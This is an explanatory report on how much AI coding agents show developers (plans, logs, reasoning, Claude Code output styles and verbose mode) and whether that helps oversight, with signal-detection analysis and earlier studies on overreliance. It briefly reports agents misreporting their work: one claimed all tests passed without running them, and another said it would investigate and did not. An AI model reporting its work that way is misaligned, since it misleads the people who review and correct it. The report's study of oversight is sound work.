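# Whether explanations from AI coding agents help developers check their work

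## What a coding agent shows its user, and how to tell whether it helps

An AI coding agent is a system that reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands and tests, and works through a programming task in many steps. Two widely used examples are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent works out how to do it. The developer's remaining work is mostly oversight, which means understanding what the agent did, noticing mistakes, and correcting or stopping the agent.

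Coding agents produce a lot of text as they work, and users can often choose how much of it to see. Seeing more may help developers check the work better, or it may just make the work look more convincing. Which happens depends on the kind of text and on what counts as checking better.

### One bug fix, from request to merge

In an invented example, a shop in New York has a billing program that stores the time of every sale in UTC, the world's reference time, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter and four during daylight saving time. The program stores a sale made at 11 p.m. on 31 March as 3 a.m. on 1 April, so the monthly report counts it in April. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this.

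The agent starts with a plan to find the function that picks the month, have it convert each time to New York time first, add a test for the 31 March sale, and run all the tests. There is nothing wrong with this plan, but the developer can amend it before any work begins. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with their own agents and found that the plan also serves as the agent's instructions, so people often revise it several times before letting the agent start.

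The agent may also send an approval request before it edits a file or runs a command, showing the exact edit or command and waiting for a yes or no. How often it does this depends on the settings. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, some of whom kept lists of things the agent must never delete, while others had left the default settings alone. Because an approval request concerns a single action, it is a poor basis for judging whether the whole fix is right.

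As the agent works, its action log records the files it reads, the edits it makes, the commands it runs and the test results. The log may also include a reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer or action, or a reasoning summary, which is a shortened version for the user. In the invented task, the mistake appears in the trace, where the agent writes that New York is five hours behind UTC, so it will subtract five hours. A developer reading along could catch this, but most of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Park and colleagues added a stage called "Wait" to their account of supervision because developers do other things while the agent works.

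When the agent finishes, the developer can open the diff, which shows the lines of code a change adds and removes. Here the new line subtracts five hours from the stored time before reading the month. All the tests pass. The new one passes because 3 a.m. minus five hours is 10 p.m. on 31 March, which is an hour off but in the right month. In summer, that hour can put a sale in the wrong month. The program stores a sale made at 12:30 a.m. on 1 July as 4:30 a.m., and the new code changes that to 11:30 p.m. on 30 June, so the sale is counted in June's report. This is a silent defect, a fault that the visible tests do not reveal. A developer who thinks of summer time can see it in the diff.

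Finally, the agent writes in its closing summary that the report now groups sales by New York time and that all tests pass. The developer opens a pull request, a proposed code change with a written description, for a colleague to review before it is merged into the main code. The colleague reads the description, glances at the diff and merges the change. In this example, the plan was good and the tests passed. Several of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated a good plan as if it accurately represented the work, or passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

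### More of the record, or more explanation

A coding agent set to "say more" can show more of the record, such as every command with its full output instead of one collapsed line. It can also add explanation, which is text an AI system writes to describe or justify its output. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that adds such text.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, draw the line by asking who wrote the thing. The scaffold, meaning the ordinary software around the model that carries out its actions, writes the log as the actions happen. The agent composes the plan and the closing report. By that test the diff and the raw test output belong with the record. A reasoning trace belongs with the agent's own prose, even though it scrolls past in the same window as the log. (Often there is little of it to see. Only 11.5% of the 5,851 real coding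 sessions they analysed contained any reasoning text, with a median length of 40 characters.)

An agent's log is long and dull, but each entry records an action that took place. An explanation is selective and may not be faithful, meaning that it may not truly describe what the system did or why. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, the agent took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims in its closing report. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions are unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. But a report can also contain claims that the log doesn't support. In one session, the agent searched through the test files without running them, then reported that all tests passed.

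For the date bug, opening the full log and the new test would let the developer see that the agent had tried only one date. Asking for more explanation might well produce a paragraph on why programs should store times in UTC and convert them late, which is correct and instructive but wouldn't help the developer find the missing hour. It might also produce a sentence defending the figure of five hours, which would put the mistake where the developer could see it. So it is hard to say in advance whether prose will help or harm, because that depends on whether it covers the part that is wrong.

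Showing more of the record doesn't automatically help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each, using an agent that mainly operates a web browser. When participants saw the full display of plan, actions, summaries and screenshots, they complained that it was wordy and missed small errors that mattered. One task asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

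The researchers then tried condensing the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants who saw a flowchart of its steps judged it correctly 39% of the time. With a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, the figure was 65%. The two displays were tested on different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. The reasons participants gave may be more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, as it does in the date example. A complete and faithful list of the agent's assumptions in that example would include "New York is always five hours behind UTC", which would probably help the user more than any account of the steps.

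### Five things that "helps" can mean

Suppose an experimenter gives half of a group of developers extra text and wants to know whether it helped them. There are at least five things to measure, and studies often run them together:

- Trust, a person's general attitude to the agent, usually from a questionnaire.
- Confidence, how sure the person is about one particular judgement, such as that this fix is correct.
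- Agreement, how often the person accepts what the AI produced.
- Comprehension, how well the person can recall, predict or extend the code, measured by questions or tasks. (In which month will the report put a sale at half past midnight on 1 July?)
- Detection, whether the person finds the faults that are there.

Only comprehension and detection measure oversight directly, because oversight is an ability, and only these two test it with tasks the person can get wrong. Trust and confidence are states of mind. A rise in trust is good if the agent deserves it and bad otherwise, but a trust questionnaire doesn't measure whether the agent deserves it. Agreement depends heavily on how good the agent is. If an agent gets 80 changes in 100 right, a reviewer who accepts them all without looking agrees with it completely and is right 80% of the time without doing any oversight.

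The literature on oversight has the same emphasis. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (the ability to know what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. Extra text on a screen can mainly improve epistemic access, and testing whether it has means checking what the person now knows or can spot. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue more narrowly that oversight depends on whether errors are reliably detected.

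Comprehension and detection don't always occur together. One developer catches the date bug by typing in a July sale, without understanding the code, while another understands every line but misses the bug because they never think of summer time. Comprehension still matters in its own right because someone will have to change this code later.

Two studies also show directly that people can be confident while missing errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a finished interface around the checklist of requirements and assumptions and compared it with the original display. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), though a study of twelve people could easily miss a modest improvement. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. *Looks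 Fine to Me* (2026) separates perceived, behavioural and effective oversight because of this gap between confidence and detection. In its programming tasks, 36 participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects, so asking them only how well they had checked would have made their oversight seem effective.

### Telling good changes from bad ones

A study should measure whether an agent's explanation helps reviewers tell good changes from faulty ones, separately from whether it makes them more likely to accept or reject changes in general. Counting the faults they catch isn't enough, because a reviewer who rejects every change catches every fault.

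Psychologists' standard tool for this is signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas and some history. In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. This was partly because some were more willing than others to call an image abnormal, which is different from being worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

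Applied to code review, the theory needs two numbers. Let $H$ be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer accepts, and $F$ the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer accepts. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It turns a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ about −1.

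The picture behind the formulas is that every change leaves the reviewer with some impression of soundness. Good changes make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At zero the reviewer can't tell good from faulty at all. Acceptance bias, $c$, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the averages. A negative $c$ means a general readiness to accept, whether or not the output is correct, and a positive one a readiness to reject. (Some authors count catching a fault as the hit. That leaves $d'$ unchanged and flips the sign of $c$.)

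In an invented example, a reviewer looks at 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, without explanations, and then looks at a comparable batch with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes accepted, of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Faulty changes accepted, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| $H$ | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| $F$ | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 86 | 85 |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 1.64 | 1.72 |
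| Acceptance bias, $c$ | −0.82 | −1.38 |

Discrimination barely improves, but the reviewer becomes more willing to accept changes, and four more faulty ones get through. Overreliance, meaning acceptance of AI output that is wrong, rises from 50% of the faulty changes to 70%. Accuracy barely changes, because accepting three more good changes nearly offsets accepting four more faulty ones. A study that reported agreement would show acceptance rising from 86 changes to 93, which could easily be mistaken for a success.

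Even the small rise in $d'$ disappears under a common correction that Stanislaw and Todorov describe, which adds half a case to each count of acceptances and one case to each total. The correction is meant for when a rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make $z$ infinite, but its advocates recommend using it every time. With it, $d'$ is 1.59 in both columns.

Such a result could arise if an agent writes equally persuasive text for its good and its faulty changes. The average impression each kind makes then rises by the same amount, so the distance between the two averages stays the same, and a reviewer who keeps the old cut-off accepts more of both. To raise $d'$, the text has to contain something that differs between good and faulty changes, and the reviewer has to notice it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for such cues, and lists poor interfaces and too little time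 among the things that can keep people from noticing them.

Whether a given amount of leniency is too much depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the best cut-off. In terms of code review, the reviewer should reject a change once the evidence is more than $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a faulty change as from a good one, where

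$$\beta^* = \frac{\text{share of good changes}}{\text{share of faulty changes}} \times \frac{\text{what is at stake in judging a good change}}{\text{what is at stake in judging a faulty one}}$$

With 80 good changes to 20 faulty ones, and both kinds of error equally harmful, the best cut-off, $\beta^*$, is 4. In the invented example, the reviewer's cut-off is about 3.9 without explanations, which is almost exactly right, and about 10.8 with them. The higher cut-off would make sense only if rejecting a good change did about 2.7 times as much harm as letting a fault through. In billing software, one would expect letting a fault through to do more harm.

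People can also be biased towards rejecting AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes, none of them about code. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's first judgement, people accepted it 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Putting these rates into the formulas gives a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and leaned towards rejecting both. Since the contradicting advice was right more often than not, anything that made people accept more of it across the board would have raised their accuracy, even if they got no better at spotting bad advice.

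$d'$ is independent of bias only if the impressions from good and faulty items both follow a bell curve, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful. An experimenter can test these assumptions with graded ratings, from "certainly faulty" to "certainly fine", but not with plain accept-or-reject decisions. Even to calculate $H$ and $F$, the experimenter needs both good and faulty changes and has to know which are which. If the defects are silent, the experimenter usually has to plant them.

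## Claude Code's explanatory style and the dispute over its shortened output

Claude Code's output styles change how much the agent explains, while a separate "verbose" setting changes how much of its action log appears on screen. In early 2026, Anthropic shortened the log shown by default. Many users objected, and their complaints describe how developers use the log while the agent is still working.

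### Output styles

With every request, Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions on how to behave. An output style adds further instructions for a whole session. The Default style adds none, so the model works from the standard prompt for software engineering. Anthropic's *Output styles*, the current documentation, describes four other built-in styles, and three of them change how much Claude explains: Explanatory, Learning and Concise. (The fourth, Proactive, has Claude start work at once and make routine decisions without asking.)

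In the Explanatory style, Claude does the task as it would by default and adds short explanations of its choices. Each explanation appears in the conversation next to the code it concerns, in a block labelled "Insight", and makes two or three points about the project or the new code. Claude doesn't write Insights into the files as comments, so a colleague who later reviews the pull request won't see them unless someone copies them into the description.

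The Learning style adds the same Insights and also asks the user to write some of the code. Claude handles the routine parts but leaves a few lines for the user when there is a real design decision, such as error handling or a business rule that could reasonably work in more than one way. It marks the place with the comment `TODO(human)`, tells the user what it has already built, what to write and what to consider, and then waits. Once the user has written the lines, Claude gives one Insight about them and continues.

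In the billing example, the line that picks the month could plausibly be such a gap. A developer who fills it by calling a standard time-zone library, which accounts for daylight saving time, avoids the bug, but one who subtracts five hours repeats the agent's mistake and then relies on Claude's Insight about the line to mention that the offset changes in summer. Either way, the developer has to think about the line that matters, which reading an explanation doesn't guarantee. The drawback is that the agent stops and waits, so the developer can't do something else while it works.

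In the Concise style, by contrast, Claude puts the result in its first sentence and drops the step-by-step narration and closing recap. It still gives error reports, failing test output and security warnings in full, but these exceptions cover only known problems. In the billing example, all the tests pass, so Claude has no error to report, and a short answer would probably leave out the assumption about the five hours.

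Some users want even less prose than the default. *Quit Blabbing, Claude Code! Shorter Answers with Output Styles*, by a developer at the consultancy Atomic Object, presents a custom style called "terse", with instructions to answer in one to three lines and leave out any explanation the user didn't request.

### How the styles have changed since 2025

Claude Code once had only the Explanatory and Learning styles besides the default. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, non-default styles left out some of the standard instructions, including those to answer concisely and to verify code with tests. A developer who turned on Explanatory in 2025 therefore got more prose from an agent that lacked its usual instruction to test its work. The built-in styles now keep the standard engineering instructions. Custom styles still drop them unless their writer sets `keep-coding-instructions` to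 true, as the "terse" style does.

This makes 2025 experience with the Explanatory style hard to interpret. If a team had found more faults in finished code with this style than with the default, they couldn't have known whether the explanations had made people careless or the agent had tested less.

The other changes are smaller. Anthropic removed the `/output-style` command in version 2.1.91 and later restored it. The command's current form requires version 2.1.269 or later, and the Concise style requires version 2.1.237 or later. Before version 2.1.251, a new style took effect only after the user cleared the conversation or started a new session. Now it applies from the next message.

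Turning on the Explanatory style doesn't guarantee explanations. The name is case-sensitive in a settings file, so a developer who writes "explanatory" instead of "Explanatory" gets the Default style. Styles also don't apply to most subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. And a style is only an instruction, which the model can fail to follow. Anyone studying the Explanatory style would have to check that the Insights appeared.

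Anthropic recommends the styles mainly for learning. Its *Claude Code power user tips* suggests Explanatory for people who are new to a codebase, and lists it alongside diagrams and spaced repetition. A different part of the article covers catching mistakes and recommends giving Claude ways to check its own output, such as tests or a browser. The article calls this its most important tip.

One of the suggested prompts does test the developer's understanding, by telling Claude to "grill me on these changes" and not to open a pull request until the developer passes. This demands more of the developer than reading an Insight, but an agent that overlooked daylight saving time is unlikely to ask about it.

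### Verbose mode and the reasoning display

Verbose mode shows more of the log but doesn't ask the model to explain anything. By default, Claude Code shows only a brief summary of each tool call (a single action, such as reading a file or running a command). The summary for a command might be the command itself and the number of lines it printed. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, verbose mode shows the full input and output of every tool call as it happens. A user can turn it on from the `/config` menu, in a settings file, or for one session by starting the program with `--verbose`.

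Developers can also press Ctrl+O to open a more detailed view of the whole session without changing the setting. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* lists that view's shortcuts for showing everything or opening the conversation in a text editor. If something looks wrong, pressing Esc stops the agent mid-task and keeps the work done so far, so the log is useful before there is a diff to review.

By default, Claude Code shows only a collapsed stub in place of Claude's reasoning. A separate setting lets the user expand the stub and read a summary. The setting doesn't change how much the model reasons, and whether such text accurately describes that reasoning is a separate question. *Claude Code Configuration*, a set of user notes by dsebastien, dates the hidden default to version 2.1.69 and gives faster responses as the reason. It also warns that transcripts saved with the summaries hidden lack the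 raw reasoning, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the model had begun reasoning less. Researchers who count reasoning text in saved sessions, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did, have to account for settings like this one.

Through version 2.1.256, Claude Code also offered model-written explanations of single commands, which users could get by pressing Ctrl+E when asked to approve a command. Anthropic removed the feature in the next version.

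### "Read 3 files"

Verbose mode worked differently at the start of 2026. In the January note *verbose mode*, cboone (2026) recommended the mode because it showed all of Claude's thinking, which made it easier to notice when a session was going astray.

Anthropic then shortened Claude Code's default display, replacing the list of files it was reading with lines such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)". Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* collected some of the reactions. One developer wrote that knowing what Claude was reading helped to "catch mistakes early and steer the conversation". A defender of the change replied that it let people concentrate on diffs and command output.

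Users complained on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports for Claude Code. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team discussed the complaints there and released several rounds of changes. The team changed verbose mode instead of adding a new switch for file names. Cherny wrote on the discussion site Hacker News (as bcherny) that verbose mode now showed only file paths, while Ctrl+O showed the model's thinking and the output of subagents and hooks (a user's own scripts, which Claude Code runs at set points). Another commenter, JV00, wrote that as of version 2.1.39 verbose mode listed the files read and the search patterns, but not the files' contents.

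This solved the problem for one group of users but caused a new one for another. People who had used verbose mode to read the model's thinking now had to open a separate view. One user, adastra22, had scripts that used the old verbose output for logging and would have to rebuild that logging. Others didn't try the new verbose mode because they assumed it still produced too much text. When a commenter suggested that a new name would have been clearer, Cherny agreed that they "probably should have renamed it".

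WXLCKNO posted *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* to Hacker News on 11 February 2026, and the discussion drew several hundred comments. The shortened display was already in use by then. Cherny said Anthropic had tested it internally for more than a month before release.

The meaning of "verbose" has since changed again. Anthropic now documents it as showing full input and output, which is much more than the list of paths Cherny described in February. Advice about verbose mode from early 2026 may therefore not match what users see today, and a study that used the mode would need to report the Claude Code version.

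### Too much output or too little

Cherny defended the shorter output by saying that Claude Code had come to produce too much to fit on the screen. When it first came out, he wrote, the model could work for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. Users had complained that the log overwhelmed them, and some terminals, the text windows in which Claude Code runs, were slow to display so much. He wanted the default view to show what was most relevant and let people open the rest when they needed it. He expected to hide more as models became more reliable, but didn't think they were reliable enough yet to hide everything.

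This argument has some merit. If a model makes fewer mistakes, each line of its log is less likely to reveal one but takes just as long to read. Signal detection theory also implies that when a smaller share of changes are faulty, developers should need less evidence to accept one. But a wrong start does more damage in a longer run, because the agent can build hours of work on it. A shorter log can also leave out the information that would have shown the developer that the run had gone wrong.

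The critics mostly wanted to notice when Claude had started off wrong. steinnes used the file names to decide when to interrupt Claude and give it more context, which saved thousands of tokens, the units of text used to measure model use. btown, a chief technology officer working on a large codebase, said that files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of a business, and that at least once a day an agent would start in the wrong part. btown wanted to see the names for the first few seconds, confirm that Claude was looking in the right place, and then move on to another task. Verbose mode sounded to btown like far more supervision than this check required.

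Listing three file names, as these users wanted, takes up only slightly more room than "Read 3 files", but it is much more useful because a developer who knows the project can compare the names with the files the task should involve. The count alone gives little indication of whether the agent opened the right files. Limiting output is therefore a good reason to hide the contents of files, but only a weak reason to hide their names.

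File names are also of limited help, since in the billing example the agent opens the right file and then makes a false assumption about the clock. Another commenter, Wowfunhappy, missed having the reasoning display because it had made wrong assumptions quicker to spot. trb used it to catch a different failure, in which Claude would write that it needed to look into several things to understand a problem and then not look into them. A person needs both the reasoning and the log to notice that.

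The hardest case for Cherny's design came from a developer who uses a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud. A sighted user can skim a long log, but this developer has to listen to it line by line. The developer couldn't tell from "Read 3 files" what the agent was doing with the code, and said verbose mode included subagent transcripts, thinking and whole files. The developer wanted file names and search patterns back in the main display as a middle option. If JV00 was right about version 2.1.39, the complaint about whole files may describe an earlier version. Cherny accepted that subagent output was still a problem and promised a fix in the next release.

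In March 2026, Hinderer (2026), in *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue*, told other screen-reader users that Claude Code also drew its own cursor, which their software couldn't easily follow. Anthropic had closed and locked three earlier reports of this. It has since added a screen reader mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode prints plain lines of text in order and starts each message with a label for its type, such as reply, thinking or tool activity. The mode also keeps the terminal's real cursor where the user is typing. Users can search for the labels to jump between parts of a long session. They have to turn the mode on themselves because Claude Code doesn't detect screen readers.

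### A different default in Qwen Code

Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code, shows detailed output by default, unlike Claude Code, but users can switch to a compact view. According to Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, Ctrl+O switches between short and detailed output in both programs, but in Claude Code it shows the details temporarily, while in Qwen Code it changes a preference that is saved for later sessions.

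The default probably matters more than the shortcut. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had never changed their agent's approval settings, and display settings are even easier to ignore. Among users who never open the settings, those on Qwen Code see the details and may tire of them, while those on Claude Code see summaries and may not know what is missing.

### What the evidence measures

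Anthropic had some evidence for the shorter display. Cherny wrote that the month of internal use had led to a design "that most users preferred". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reported that the company gives new Claude Code features to its own staff first and releases only those that they keep using. This is a sensible way to find out whether a feature is annoying, but it is poor at detecting whether people miss faults, because someone who misses a fault often doesn't know it and has no reason to stop using the feature. Anthropic's engineers also know the product better than most customers, so they may find it easier to guess what a summary line hides.

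The critics' evidence has a different weakness: it comes from people who cared enough to comment, and they tend to remember the times when a file name helped. They may also have interrupted runs that would have turned out fine. Still, several of them described seeing a wrong file, stopping the agent and correcting it. Their reports are good evidence that file names can help experienced developers, but they don't show how often.

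The web-browsing studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues partly support both sides. Participants had trouble with the full display, which fits Cherny's worry about overload. But results were better with the list of assumptions, which suggests that what the agent shows matters as well as how much.

An experimenter could test the shortened display directly by showing developers the same runs and varying only whether they saw a count of files, the file names or the full output. In some runs, the agent would start in the wrong part of the project. The experimenter would record how soon developers stopped those runs and how often they stopped good ones.

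To measure how the Explanatory style's Insights affect readers, an experiment would also need to show everyone the same finished diff and include the Insights for only half of them. Changing the style changes the model's instructions, so Claude may write different code even if it is meant to do the task in the same way.

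## Earlier experiments on AI advice

Well before developers had coding agents, researchers ran similar experiments in which everyone saw the same AI output but only some people saw an explanation. The AI gave advice on a single decision, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and a person made the final choice. Many researchers expected explanations to help, because someone who can see the reason for a recommendation should notice when the reason is bad.

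In early experiments, people who saw explanations often made more accurate decisions. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in the studies it reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with the AI more would raise their scores. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with AI advice 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%, so participants with AI advice would have done better by copying every answer.

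### Explanations and agreement

Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, compared with 85–87% for people working alone in pilot studies, and on 65% of the LSAT questions, compared with 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, with about 100 completing each version of each task. On the reviews, workers earned five cents for each correct answer and an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, so copying the AI wouldn't have earned the bonus.

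Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted phrases, and for the LSAT questions it was a short written argument.

People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence figure. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence figure and 88% when the AI also explained its recommendation. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations by human experts didn't raise accuracy either, though 70% of the participants who saw one version of them on the beer reviews rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only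 the confidence figure.

The exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to discount its advice. The baseline also included a confidence figure, which already gave people some idea of which advice to doubt, so explanations might have looked better compared with a bare recommendation.

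### Making people think first

One possible reason for these results is that people don't read explanations closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people instead form a general view of the AI's competence, and that the mere presence of an explanation can make that view more favorable. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they decide.

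The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, but a quarter of the time its advice missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a harmless ingredient. Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Those in the cognitive forcing groups had to choose before seeing the advice and could then revise their choice, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

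When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, people who saw the advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing groups. The forcing groups picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the advice immediately. People with no AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy from the bad advice.

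The explanation did little to help participants catch this kind of mistake. It gave estimates of how much carbohydrate each substitute would save and how similar it would taste, but the AI's error was in identifying the food on the plate. The display also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and participants could have caught the error by comparing that list with the photograph.

Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it. The gain on wrong advice must therefore have come with a loss on correct advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Under the signal detection formulas, these averages give a $d'$ of about 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, and a $c$ of about −0.5 without forcing and −0.2 with it. This rough calculation suggests that forcing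 made people less ready to accept advice and somewhat better at telling good advice from bad.

It is less clear how much effort the forcing versions added. Participants rated them as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but didn't find the task more difficult. Forcing was also less helpful to people who don't enjoy demanding thought. When the advice was wrong, people who do enjoy it got both the ingredient and the substitute right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. The others did so 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, which wasn't a significant difference.

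Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. This is a reason to be careful about choosing a display based on user preferences, which Anthropic partly did with Claude Code's shortened log.

A forcing step for a coding agent might hide the closing summary until the developer has read the diff and made a first judgement. But this could also make developers stubborn. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted their first judgement.

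### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) gave a different account of the earlier failures in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people choose, not necessarily consciously, whether checking is worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people will often just accept the answer. On this view, the beer reviews may have been too easy for an explanation to save much work, and the LSAT arguments may have been too hard to follow.

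Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn from the start to the exit it recommended. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are tedious to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) didn't help in mazes of any size, presumably because following the words through the maze was too much work. When the path was drawn in blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though that group had only 15 people.

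Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. The amounts they gave up implied that they valued a drawn path about 19 credits more than a written one, on a task that paid 100 credits.

These results are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the mazes were a favourable case because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong explanation. A coding agent that fails to account for daylight saving time may write a sensible explanation that doesn't mention it.

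### A solved maze and a film review

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argued that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its examples include a maze and a film review.

Solving a maze can mean trying many routes, but checking a solution means following one line. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, there is a way out, no matter how the AI found it. If the line crosses a wall, the AI hasn't shown a way out, although there may still be one.

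In the film example, an AI wrongly classifies a review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. But the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. Whether a review is positive depends on all of it, so a reader can't check the AI's answer from the highlighted sentence alone. A reader who goes through the whole review to make sure has done the task without the AI's help.

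This has little to do with the explanation's format. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm. A drawn path is no longer enough if the question is which of three exits is nearest, because the person would need to see the best route to each.

In the billing example, an explanation that New York is five hours behind UTC resembles the highlighted praise because it is accurate for part of the year and leaves out the rest. If the agent instead gave the developer a command that shows which month a sale at 12:30 a.m. on 1 July falls in, running it once would expose the bug. But a correct result would verify the code only for that date.

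Fok and Weld also listed 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification, and people working with the AI did no better than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and people and the AI together did better than either alone. The remaining three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, showed the same gain without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Predicting the results of new studies would be a stronger test.

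### When checking pays

The cost argument can be put in a simple formula. Checking an agent's change before merging it pays when

$$p \times q \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the developer's believed chance that the change contains a fault, $q$ is the chance that checking would find it, $L$ is the loss avoided by finding it, and $C$ is the cost of checking. This is a simplification of the framework that Vasconcelos and colleagues use, in which people can also do the task themselves and may check simply because they enjoy it.

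Suppose a developer thinks that one change in ten has a fault, that a check would find it 60% of the time, and that finding it now would save 300 minutes of work later. By those estimates, a check would save an average of 18 minutes of later work.

| | $p$ | $q$ | $L$ (minutes) | $C$ (minutes) | $p \times q \times L$ | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.6 | 300 | 25 | 18 | No |
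| Explanation that makes checking quicker | 0.10 | 0.6 | 300 | 12 | 18 | Yes |
| The same explanation in persuasive prose | 0.03 | 0.6 | 300 | 12 | 5.4 | No |

In the last row, the explanation still makes checking faster, but it also leads the developer to believe that faults are rare. If one change in ten still has a fault, skipping the check saves the developer 12 minutes but loses 18 on average, a net loss of six minutes per unchecked change. Checking would seem worthwhile to the developer again only if it took less than 5.4 minutes.

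In the experiments, the drawn path lowered $C$, the higher pay raised $L$, and the blue line lowered $C$ and probably raised $q$. Explanations can also raise or lower $q$ by directing the developer's attention towards the fault or away from it.

The formula leaves out the time developers lose to false alarms and what they learn about the code while checking. It also requires numbers that developers rarely have, especially $L$.

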